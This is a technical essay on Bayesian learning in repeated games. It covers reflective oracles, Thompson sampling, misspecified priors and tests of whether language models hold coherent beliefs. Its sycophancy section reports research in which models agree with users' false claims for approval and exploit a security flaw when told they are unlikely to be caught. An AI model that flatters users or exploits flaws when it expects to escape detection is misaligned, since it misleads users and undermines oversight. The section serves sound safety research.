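An obvious class for this game contains every strategy that shows heads with a fixed probability. Foster and Young (2001) use it in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* to explain the economist John Nachbar's criticism of Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Suppose each player starts with a uniform prior over the other's probability of heads and considers only the next round. If B has shown heads 60 times in 100 rounds, A puts the probability of heads next time at 61/102, or about 0.6. A's best response is to show heads for certain. B reasons the same way about A.

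Each player shows heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, depending on what the other has done so far, but each believes the other is flipping a biased coin. No fixed probability describes how they actually play, so neither prior contains the truth. The players keep predicting heads with a probability of something like 0.6 when the correct probability is 0 or 1.

Their long-run averages still approach the equilibrium, with each player choosing heads about half the time. Someone who tested the players by counting heads could wrongly conclude that they had learned to play the equilibrium.

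Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the trouble isn't limited to this class. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise the result, no class of strategies for games like matching pennies has all of these properties:

- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- *Purity*: for every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also has a deterministic one that uses only actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
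- *Consistency*: each player always has an approximately best response in the class.

To see the conflict, suppose A has a deterministic best response in the class. By symmetry, the class also contains the strategy that shows the opposite side from A in every round. If B follows that strategy, A should learn to predict B's moves and then match them, but it can't, because B always shows the opposite side.

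The same kind of argument explains why AIXI's prior, which covers only computable environments, leaves out AIXI. If AIXI were a program, an opponent at matching pennies could run it and show the other side of the coin. AIXI's prior would include this opponent, so an AIXI that knew the rules would learn to predict it and start winning, which is impossible. AIXI therefore can't be a program, and if two AIXIs meet, neither one's prior includes the environment it is in. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

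Foster and Young's own theorem doesn't depend on the players' priors, or even on their being Bayesian. Before play begins, every payoff changes by a small random amount, and each player sees only its own payoffs. Suppose A then gets 1.03 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. If A looks only one round ahead, it is willing to randomise only if it thinks B will show heads with probability exactly 1/2.03, or about 0.4926.

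A's prediction depends on what it has seen. After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible histories, about a million, so A can hold at most that many different predictions. If the other payoff stays fixed, each prediction makes A indifferent for only one value of the payoff for matching on heads. A payoff drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of equaling any of those values.

So A shows one side for certain, and by the same reasoning so does B. If both players predicted well, each would know almost exactly what the other was about to do, and the one about to lose would switch. Therefore, at least one of them predicts badly in every round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who look ahead, for two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses every action. If the random amounts are small enough, with probability 1 some player never learns to predict the other, and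 play never settles near an equilibrium.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

If two programs, A and B, try to predict each other by simulation, they never finish, because A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the *reflective oracle* as a way around this. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the device.

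A question has three parts: a program T, an input x, and a number p between 0 and 1. T can flip coins and put its own questions to the oracle, and its output is 0 or 1. The question is whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, an oracle O is reflective if it meets two requirements for every question:

$$\Pr[T^O(x)=1]>p\ \Rightarrow\ O\text{ answers yes}$$

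$$\Pr[T^O(x)=0]>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O\text{ answers no}$$

The notation $T^O$ means T running with access to O. If T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, neither requirement applies, and the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. If T sometimes runs forever, the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output.

The freedom to answer at random prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the answer is yes it outputs 0, and if the answer is no it outputs 1. The table shows what happens for different oracles:

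| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Required answer | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always no | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes | No |

Only a fair coin flip works. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the only case where the oracle may answer at random.

It isn't obvious that a single oracle can satisfy the requirements for every program at once. Wyeth and colleagues prove that one exists using a fixed-point theorem from the same family as those used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. The two problems are also related in substance, because the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer is in effect playing matching pennies against the oracle, and the solution is the equilibrium of that game.

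### Building the prior

With a reflective oracle, the construction of a prior that contains its own best responses takes four steps.

The first is to read off probabilities. To find how likely a program is to output 1, an agent can ask whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to within about a thousandth. The agent never runs the program, so two agents can ask about each other without endlessly simulating each other.

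Next, the agent has to choose the best action. It can estimate what each action is worth as precisely as it likes, but if two actions are worth exactly the same, no amount of precision will show that they tie. So the agent asks the oracle instead. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and write V(a) for the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

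$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If a is better, the oracle must answer yes, and if b is better, it must answer no. In the stag hunt, with a probability of 0.8 that the other agent hunts stag, stag is worth 3.2/4 = 0.8 and hare is worth 3/4 = 0.75. The program outputs 1 with a probability of 0.525, so the answer is yes and the agent hunts stag. If the actions tie, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is a best response.

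The third step is to form the prior. The class contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. Without an oracle, no program could list exactly the strategies that always produce an action, because no program can tell which others will run forever. With one, every program on the list counts, because the oracle supplies any missing probabilities. The agent gives each strategy $\pi_i$ a positive weight and predicts with the mixture

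$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_i w_i(h)\,\pi_i(a\mid h)$$

Here $w_i(h)$ is the posterior weight of strategy $\pi_i$ after history h. A program with the oracle can estimate every term in this sum, so the mixture is itself a strategy in the class. (If the prior weights don't quite add up to 1, which is common when they depend on program length, Wyeth and colleagues use a program that asks the oracle about its own earlier probabilities. It gives every strategy at least its share of the weight.)

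Finally, the agent plays a best response to the mixture. The oracle can help compute this response, as in the second step, because the mixture is in the class. The response is also in the class, so every other agent that uses the mixture gives it a positive weight w, and the ln(1/w) limit on prediction errors applies.

Wyeth and colleagues use this to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Suppose players share a reflective oracle and repeat a known game with computable payoffs forever, and each player predicts the others with the mixture and responds optimally. Then, for every ε > 0, their play almost surely comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

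In matching pennies, if the players care little about later rounds, each ends up showing heads about half the time. A Bayesian agent never does better by randomising, but as the players learn to predict each other, heads and tails become equally good for each of them, and the oracle's random answers then decide which side they show.

### How the construction avoids the impossibility results

The class lacks the purity property that Nachbar's result requires. It contains a contrary strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list at some position n, and in round n the contrary strategy never chooses the same action. So no deterministic strategy in the class always stays within the actions the contrary strategy might take.

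Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because it requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute. A continuous draw produces a computable payoff with probability zero. A designer has to write an agent's payoffs into a program, so the computable case seems more relevant to artificial agents.

The exact ties still need an explanation, because a player with computable payoffs would usually find one action slightly better. Wyeth and colleagues attribute the ties to the oracle, whose treatment of programs that run forever can shift the mixture's predictions enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. An agent that only approximates the mixture can't rely on this effect, so Foster and Young's argument may still describe such agents fairly well.

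### What was new in 2016 and in 2024

Leike and Taylor worked on both papers, and the later one corrects the earlier one in places:

| Question | Leike and colleagues | Wyeth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What does the prior cover? | Whole environments, with any other agents inside them | Also each other player's strategy separately |
| Do Bayesian players converge in a known repeated game? | Yes, but without a full proof | Yes, with a proof |
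| Do players converge in an unknown game? | Yes, if they use Thompson sampling | Same result, with more detail on how to compute the sampling |
| How many actions can a player have? | Two, for simplicity | Any finite number |

The 2016 paper was the first to find a large class of environments with a grain of truth. It showed that a program with the oracle can carry out the best policy for an agent whose prior covers every environment in the class, so other agents' environments can include that agent. It also showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which matters for whether anyone could approximate these agents. Leike's thesis contains the proofs for games with several agents.

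For known repeated games, Leike and colleagues said that convergence followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem if every agent knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues reply that this condition is unnecessary and that the 2016 paper never constructed the class of strategies the theorem needs. They supply the class and the mixture.

Both papers also describe agents that know one another's strategies from the start, rather than learning them. Every computable game has strategies that are all best responses to one another and that a program with the oracle can carry out. They remain best responses even after histories that never occur, so they meet Selten's requirement as well as Nash's. However, this result assumes the knowledge that the learning theorems are meant to explain.

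### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules. If an agent has to learn both the game and the other players' strategies, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents who play matching pennies without knowing it. A repeats heads, heads, tails, and B always shows heads, so A wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins the rest. A could win every round by always showing heads, and B could win every round by showing the opposite of A's pattern.

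Neither agent changes its pattern, because each has a prior like the one that can lock AIXI into a bad policy and so expects that changing would probably end its payoffs. Both priors also give some weight to the truth, but a Bayesian agent won't experiment if it expects that doing so would probably cause a permanent loss.

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes agents experiment. The agent repeats these steps:

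1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for a set number of rounds.
3. Update the posterior on what happened.

The agent has to follow each draw for enough rounds to cover nearly all of its remaining discounted payoff. If each round counts 60% as much as the one before and the agent is willing to ignore 1% of the total, ten rounds are enough, since 0.6^10 is about 0.006. The share it ignores shrinks towards zero over time, so it follows later draws for more and more rounds.

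Suppose B gives a probability of 5% to environments in which showing tails is harmless and profitable. About once in every 20 draws, it will draw one of them, show tails, and see that its payoffs don't stop. The environments in which showing tails would have stopped the payoffs then drop out of its posterior.

Leike and colleagues' main theorem is that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over the whole class of environments, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1, for every ε above 0. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents don't know that there are other agents.

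In matching pennies, this rules out the lopsided result. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.5 per round by flipping a coin, so a policy within 0.05 of the best has an expected payoff of at least 0.45. If both players discount later rounds equally, their payoffs add up to 1, so neither can expect more than 0.55.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling isn't a perfect Bayesian agent, though. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.95 that pressing a button will end all future payoffs, and with probability 0.05 that it will pay slightly more than usual. A perfect Bayesian agent never presses the button, but a Thompson sampler presses it whenever it draws the favourable environment, which is about once in 20 draws. This is consistent with the theorem, under which a policy is judged only against the best that is still possible. Once the payoffs have ended, every policy earns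 nothing, so the agent's policy is optimal.

Thompson sampling also doesn't lead to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Leike and colleagues note that the agents generally don't learn to respond well after events that never happen, and that this is unavoidable if they start without knowing the game.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that the prior's weights must also add up to 1 for Thompson sampling to work. Otherwise the draw may produce nothing, and the agent gets stuck. Weights based on program length can add up to less than 1, so a designer can't simply reuse AIXI's prior.

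### How close could a real agent get?

The later paper's title describes the construction as limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses at the oracle's answers eventually become accurate, but the program never indicates when they have.

The program that Leike and colleagues describe numbers all possible questions, then works in stages. At stage k, it looks for a table of answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects the table if the results contradict it. If no table at the next stage fits with the current one, it backtracks. Each answer changes only a finite number of times, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

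An agent that has to act today can't wait for that. It has to use a table whose answers may change at a later stage, and nothing in the table shows which ones will. At stage 10, the search is also over 1,025^10 possible tables, or about 10^30, to answer only ten questions. The convergence theorems apply to agents with the finished oracle, and neither paper bounds the losses of agents that use an unfinished table. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, though they hope it will lead to practical methods.

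The other difficulty would remain even if computing were free. All the players have to use the same oracle, and many different reflective oracles exist. Consider two agents in the stag hunt, each programmed to best-respond to the other with an oracle's help. There are three consistent ways for an oracle to answer their questions:

| Chance that A hunts stag | Chance that B hunts stag | Why the answers are consistent |
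|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stag is best for both |
| 0 | 0 | Hare is best for both |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | Stag and hare tie for both |

Each row is one of the game's Nash equilibria, and for each row there is a reflective oracle that gives those answers. The choice of oracle therefore selects the equilibrium. If A's designer installs an oracle for the first row and B's designer installs one for the second, A hunts stag, B hunts hare, and A gets 0. The common oracle plays much the same role as Aumann's common prior or the device that directs the two robots at the door.

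Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They suggest, speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of one culture or for the parts of a single mind. A firm that builds all the agents in a system could also give them the same oracle, but it could equally well tell each agent what the others will do.

Part of the result still holds when an agent doesn't share an oracle with the other agents it meets. Whichever oracle the agent uses, the class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, so the agent would still learn to predict any conventional software it met in a repeated game. It might fail to predict an equally powerful agent that used a different oracle.

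## Finding out what happens when the prior leaves out the truth

An agent whose prior has a grain of truth can still stay wrong forever, because it may never take the action that would reveal its mistake. If the prior is misspecified, meaning it gives the truth no weight, evidence can only lead the agent to the least wrong of its hypotheses. A designer needs to know which problem an agent has, because more experimenting can correct an untested belief but may do little for a misspecified prior.

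### A belief the agent never tests

Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B in every round, forever, and each round counts 90% as much as the one before. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B either always gives 0.9 or always gives 0.2, and one try reveals which. The agent assigns probability p to B always giving 0.9.

It is easiest to express each plan's value as an average payoff per round. Choosing A forever is worth 0.5. If the agent tries B and finds that it pays 0.9, it stays with B, which is worth 0.9. If B pays 0.2, the agent has one bad round and returns to A, which is worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. Trying B is therefore worth

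$$0.9p+0.47(1-p)=0.47+0.43p$$

This is more than 0.5 only if p is above 0.03/0.43, or about 0.07. An agent with p = 0.05 never tries B. If B pays 0.9, the agent misses out on 0.4 in every round, and p stays at 0.05 because the agent never observes any evidence about B. More patient agents are willing to try B at a lower p. The threshold is about 0.007 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.27 with a factor of 0.5.

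An agent that starts out willing to experiment can get stuck too. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 or 0 in each round, and the probability of getting 1 is 0.9 in the good case and 0.2 in the bad case. An agent with p = 0.2 should try B. But even if B is good, the first try gives 0 with probability 0.1. The agent's p then falls to 0.03, and it returns to A permanently.

The corresponding concept for several players is *self-confirming equilibrium*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) requires each player's strategy to be a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs to be correct along the path of play. Players may be wrong about what would happen off the path, since they never see it.

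In the labelling game with k = 1.5, suppose the user would use any answer labelled "confident" and check any labelled "hedged". The assistant wrongly believes that she would check both, so it labels everything "hedged". She checks every answer, as it expected. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because an assistant with a reliable answer would gain 1 by saying "confident". In the pooling equilibrium from earlier, she would check a "confident" answer too, but logs of the two cases would look identical.

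An assistant that knew the user's payoffs might be able to work out its mistake without experimenting. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium for players who have such information.

### How little it takes to trap AIXI

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers once conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment. The punishing prior from the first section is one reason it doesn't. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter call it the *dogmatic prior* and construct it by making a small change to an ordinary prior.

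Let ξ be the mixture of environments under an ordinary universal prior, and let ν be the punishing environment for some computable policy, which behaves as ξ predicts until the agent deviates and then pays nothing. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent conforms, the posterior probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is about 99% when ε = 0.01. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099, so the agent conforms as long as it expects more than 0.01 from conforming. Yet every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its original weight. This is a small change for a universal prior, in which an eight-bit difference in program length changes the weight by a factor of 256.

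In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, this prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, and its errors are about the actions it doesn't take.

Leike and Hutter stress that the problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learners in general. But they note that if the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its patience grows without limit, its policy approaches the best one. In the two-option game, growing patience would push the threshold for p towards zero, so the agent would eventually try B.

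### The least wrong model

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where learning can lead when the truth has no weight in the prior. The name refers partly to the statistician Robert Berk, who studied what happens to a posterior when every hypothesis is false. For a single agent without private information, write σ(x) for how often it takes action x, Q(y | x) for the true probability of result y, and Q_θ(y | x) for the probability under hypothesis θ. The average prediction error of θ is

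$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x\sigma(x)\,\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

This is the same measure of error, in nats, that the previous section used to bound learning errors. A strategy σ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses with the smallest K. In a game, every player's strategy must meet this condition, and the other players' strategies help determine Q.

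Bayes' rule leads the agent to these hypotheses because small differences in K add up. If one hypothesis has a K 0.01 lower than another's, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 rounds. The agent can therefore become almost certain of something false. Its strategy σ also affects which hypothesis it comes to believe, because σ determines how much each action's results count.

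Esponda and Pouzo's example of an instructor shows that plenty of experimenting may not help. A student performs twice, and the instructor praises or criticises the first performance. The two performances are actually independent draws from the same normal distribution, and her words have no effect. But she believes the second performance equals the first plus the effect of her words plus random noise.

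If she praises the better half and criticises the worse half, the students she criticises improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those she praises get worse by the same amount. This happens only because a very good or very bad performance is usually followed by a more ordinary one. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, so she criticises more. Suppose that when she misdescribes a performance, she loses reputation equal to twice the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium she then criticises about 81% of students, including many who did well. She sees the results of praise and criticism every day, but none of the hypotheses she considers includes a return to the average.

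A wrong model can also prevent an agent from settling on one action. In another of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and on average sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. He believes average sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5. The values that match his actual average sales are 42 and 4.

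If he always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. He then expects to sell 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100, so he raises his price. If he always charges 10, every model that fits his sales predicts that the low price would earn more. In the only equilibrium, he charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and 10 in the other. He keeps expecting to sell 6.7 units at the high price but sells only 2 units.

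Some wrong models are harmless. Suppose tax rates rise with income, and a worker believes that every extra pound is taxed at the same rate. Under Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions, she learns the correct average rate on extra income near what she earns, and works the right amount. But another worker believes that tax takes the same share of her total income, whatever she earns. She assumes that extra income is taxed at her average rate, when the actual rate is higher, so she works too much.

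Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that players consider only the current round's payoff, treat the world as unchanging and have slightly random payoffs. If a player's prior covers the truth, the equilibrium is also self-confirming. If the data also leave only one prediction for every action, including those the player never takes, it is a Nash equilibrium.

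### A model of sycophancy

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this theory to explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an agent either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it, and gets a reward of 1 if the user approves. The user approves with probability $q_A$ if the agent agrees and $q_C$ if it corrects the mistake.

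An agent that knew both rates would correct the user whenever $q_C$ was higher. But each hypothesis available to Xu and colleagues' agent has only one number θ, which is the approval rate for agreeing, and it sets the rate for correcting at 1 − θ. Every sign that users like agreement therefore counts as a sign that they dislike correction. If the agent agrees a share π of the time, the least wrong value is

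$$\theta^*=\pi q_A+(1-\pi)(1-q_C)$$

It agrees if θ* is above 1/2 and corrects if it is below. The outcomes are:

| Approval for correcting, agreeing | Agent that knows both rates | Agent with one number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.8, 0.6 | Corrects | Can settle on either |
| 0.4, 0.3 | Corrects | Keeps switching |
| 0.4, 0.6 | Agrees | Agrees |

With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, an agent that always agrees wins approval 60% of the time. It infers that correcting would win only 40%, so it goes on agreeing, though correcting would win 80%. An agent that always corrects is equally stable. With rates of 0.4 and 0.3, whichever action the agent takes usually fails, which makes the other look better. (An agent that remembered everything would end up agreeing a third of the time, when θ* is exactly 1/2.)

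Xu and colleagues prove that if and only if $q_C$ is above 1/2 and $q_A$ is below 1/2, correcting is the only behaviour that can persist. Making honesty more rewarding than agreement isn't enough. They apply the same mathematics to hallucination by modelling an agent that can't distinguish fluency from accuracy.

The result depends on how the designer collects approval. If people compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one and pick the better one, the two approval rates must add up to 1, so the agent's model is correct. The trap requires separate ratings, or some other arrangement in which both answers can do well or both can do badly. Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons, so the trap may be less general than the theorem suggests.

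### What the experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A simulated user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. It then received a score of 1 or 0 at the rates set by the researchers. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two rates, running each one ten times for 50 steps, and measured behaviour over the last fifth of each run.

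The results broadly matched the theory. When only correcting usually succeeded, the median rate of agreeing was near zero for every model, and when only agreeing usually succeeded, the models almost always agreed. When both usually succeeded, results varied widely between runs. When both usually failed, the models switched most often.

However, the researchers didn't train the models. "Learning" meant reading the ten most recent results in the prompt, with an instruction to maximise user satisfaction. The researchers also didn't measure a model's expectations about the action it wasn't taking. A model that simply repeated an action when it had mostly worked recently, and switched when it had mostly failed, would produce all four patterns. The experiments therefore fit the theory but don't show that a mistaken model of users caused the behaviour. They are even weaker evidence about sycophancy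 that arises during training.

A further experiment concerned deception. The payoff for exploiting a security flaw was 100 if the model got away with it and −100 if it was caught, while the payoff for reporting the flaw was 10. Exploiting has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. System prompts gave the models different beliefs about that chance, and the researchers varied the true chance from 0 to 1.

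Models whose prompt put the risk of being caught below 10% exploited the flaw almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, while models whose prompt put it above 90% almost never did, even when there was no risk. But the overconfident prompt also said that the model rarely updates its belief, even after failures, so the result may show only that the models followed their prompts.

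### How the two failures look from outside

An observer can compare what an agent predicts with what happens. The sycophantic agents in this table face approval rates of 0.8 for correcting and 0.6 for agreeing:

| Agent | Usual action: predicted, actual | Other action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option agent with p = 0.05 | A: 0.50, 0.50 | B, never tried: 0.235, 0.90 |
| Always agrees | Agree: 0.60, 0.60 | Correct, never tried: 0.40, 0.80 |
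| Must correct 10% of the time | Agree: 0.56, 0.60 | Correct: 0.44, 0.80 |
| Seller in equilibrium | Price 2: 33.3, 34 | Price 10: 6.7, 2 |

The two-option agent and the agent that always agrees make accurate predictions about everything they do. The warning sign is a firm belief about an action the agent has no results from. An observer can't tell from this sign alone whether the prior contains the truth, because both agents show it, but only the two-option agent's prior contains the truth. The observer can find out by making the agent take the action it avoids. Trying B once corrects the two-option agent, but the agreeing agent keeps underestimating the approval for corrections, as the third row shows.

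Errors that don't shrink indicate a misspecified prior. Under the ln(1/w) limit on learning errors, an agent that gives the truth a weight of one in a million has a total expected error of at most 13.8 nats. The agent in the third row averages about 0.03 nats of error per round in the long run, so its total would pass that limit after about 460 rounds.

### Remedies and their costs

*Wider priors* can include the truth that a narrower prior left out. If the sycophantic agent could estimate the two approval rates separately, it would learn from a few corrections that users like them. But an agent that always agreed would still make no corrections, so widening the prior can replace a misspecified prior with a belief the agent never tests. Adding hypotheses also leaves less weight for each one and slows learning. Esponda and Pouzo limit their learning model to hypotheses with finitely many parameters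 because, with infinitely many, Bayesian updating can fail to reach the truth under most priors, even when the prior covers it.

*Forced exploration* works well when mistakes do little harm. For the two-option agent with p = 0.05, trying B once lowers its expected payoff by less than 2%. In 2013, the computer scientist Tor Lattimore described BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration. Its average performance over time approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

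As with Thompson sampling, the drawback is that the agent must sometimes do things it considers very likely to be disastrous. Exploration also does little to fix a misspecified prior. With approval rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the sycophantic agent would need to correct users more than 25% of the time before correcting them looked better under its model.

Xu and colleagues propose restricting the prior instead, so that the agent can't hold the beliefs that would justify a harmful action. For example, a separate module that estimates the risk of being caught could be built so that it can't output a low number. They suggest several ways to build in such limits but don't test any in a trained system. The protection also depends on the payoffs. If the agent can't put the risk below 90%, it won't exploit a flaw for a payoff of 100, but it will for any payoff above 1,000.

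*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, replaces a single probability distribution with a set C of distributions. The agent picks the policy π whose worst expected utility over the set is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in C}\ E_P[u\mid\pi]$$

This rule permits the choices in Ellsberg's urn that no single prior can explain. If C contains every possible mix of black and yellow balls, the probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of drawing black could be as low as 0. The probability of drawing black or yellow is 2/3, while the probability of drawing red or yellow could be as low as 1/3.

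A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose an agent assumes only that corrections win approval at least 70% of the time. In the worst case, correcting the user gets 0.7 and agreeing gets 0, because the assumption sets no minimum for agreeing, so the agent corrects the user. True approval rates of 0.8 for correcting and 0.6 for agreeing fit this assumption, though the agent never has to specify them. The agent can also hold a prior over several such sets of distributions and learn which ones fit. To keep its plans consistent as it learns, it must track the reward it would have expected under each distribution if events had gone differently.

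The guarantee fails if the truth lies outside the set, but a larger set makes the agent more cautious. In the two-option game, an agent whose set includes every p from 0 to 0.5 judges trying B by its worst case, which is worth 0.47, so it chooses A forever. An ordinary Bayesian agent with p = 0.25 would try B.

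## Testing whether a trained system has beliefs and acts on them

To find out whether an agent's prior leaves out the truth, an observer has to know what the agent predicts. The specifications of the two-option agent and the seller included their probabilities, but nobody specifies a language model's probabilities. The model can answer a question with "60%", but that number may have no connection with anything else it does.

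Suppose a system says that a bill will become law with probability 0.6. A committee will vote on the bill tomorrow, and the system gives approval a probability of 1/2. Three tests show whether it treats these numbers as a perfect Bayesian agent would:

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Are its probabilities coherent? | It says 0.4 for the bill failing | It says 0.5 for the bill failing |
| Does it revise them by Bayes' rule? | It would move to 0.8 after approval and 0.4 after rejection | It would move to 0.8 after approval and 0.3 after rejection |
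| Does it act on them? | It pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill becomes law | It wants to make money but refuses the ticket |

None of these tests asks whether 0.6 is a good forecast. A system can pass all of them and be wrong about most bills.

### Coherent answers

If an agent's probabilities are coherent, the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, an event is never more probable than a broader event that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. An agent that breaks one of these rules is open to a Dutch book.

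In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built ten sets of forecasting questions for each rule, on subjects such as a new film's score on a review site. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), Gemma 4 31B (2026) and Qwen 2.5 32B (2024), which doesn't reason before it answers. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule showed violations in more than half of the sets. When they asked the related questions in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma in one set out of 30.

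In a single chat, a model can read its earlier answers and choose later ones that fit. The single-chat results therefore show that Gemini and Gemma can apply the rules, but not that either has a stable set of probabilities behind all its chats. The results from separate chats matter more for a company whose assistant talks to thousands of users separately. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that earlier models' judgments were also often incoherent, with systematic errors like those people make.

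*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests only for outright contradictions between a model's repeated answers to the same question. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but *model organisms*, which researchers fine-tune on narrow data to study a particular trait, typically did so often. An experiment on a model organism may therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary model believes.

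### Revising a probability

The failing system in the table says 0.6 now, and expects to move to 0.8 or 0.3 with equal probability. Its expected probability after the vote is

$$0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.3=0.55$$

A Bayesian agent's expected posterior equals its prior, which statisticians call the *martingale property*. If the agent expected new evidence to lower its probability for a claim on average, it should have lowered that probability already.

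A bookmaker could use this gap to make the system lose money whatever the committee decides, just as one could with the agent in the first section that updated incorrectly.

The test doesn't show which number is wrong. The system could fix the problem by starting from 0.55, by moving to 0.4 after a rejection, or by giving approval a probability of 0.6.

A system whose probability stayed at 0.6 whatever the committee did would also have the right average, so a full test needs likelihoods. Suppose the system's stated probability of committee approval is 2/3 for a bill that becomes law and 1/4 for one that doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives 0.6 × 2/3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 after an approval and 0.6 × 1/3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 after a rejection.

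Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, applied the averaging test to medical diagnoses. They asked models for the probability of a disease, its probability given a further fact about the patient, and the probability of that fact. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025, typically had much larger errors than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities.

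Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, ran the full test on seven models from 2024 and 2025. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked it to answer T or F to whether the patient had diabetes, and took the probability it gave to T as its prior. They then revealed the other measurements, asked again, and compared the new probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The mean squared difference ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B (a typical difference of about 24 percentage points) to about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 50 points). The extra measurements made every model's predictions worse except GPT-4o's.

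Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. Models do much better when they can work through the calculation, as Filbry and colleagues showed with invented proteins. The prompt gave a model a prior over eight classes of protein and the exact probabilities that governed six experiments. The model chose an experiment, saw the result, stated its posterior and chose again. Without reasoning, all five open models, from Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three 2026 models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program.

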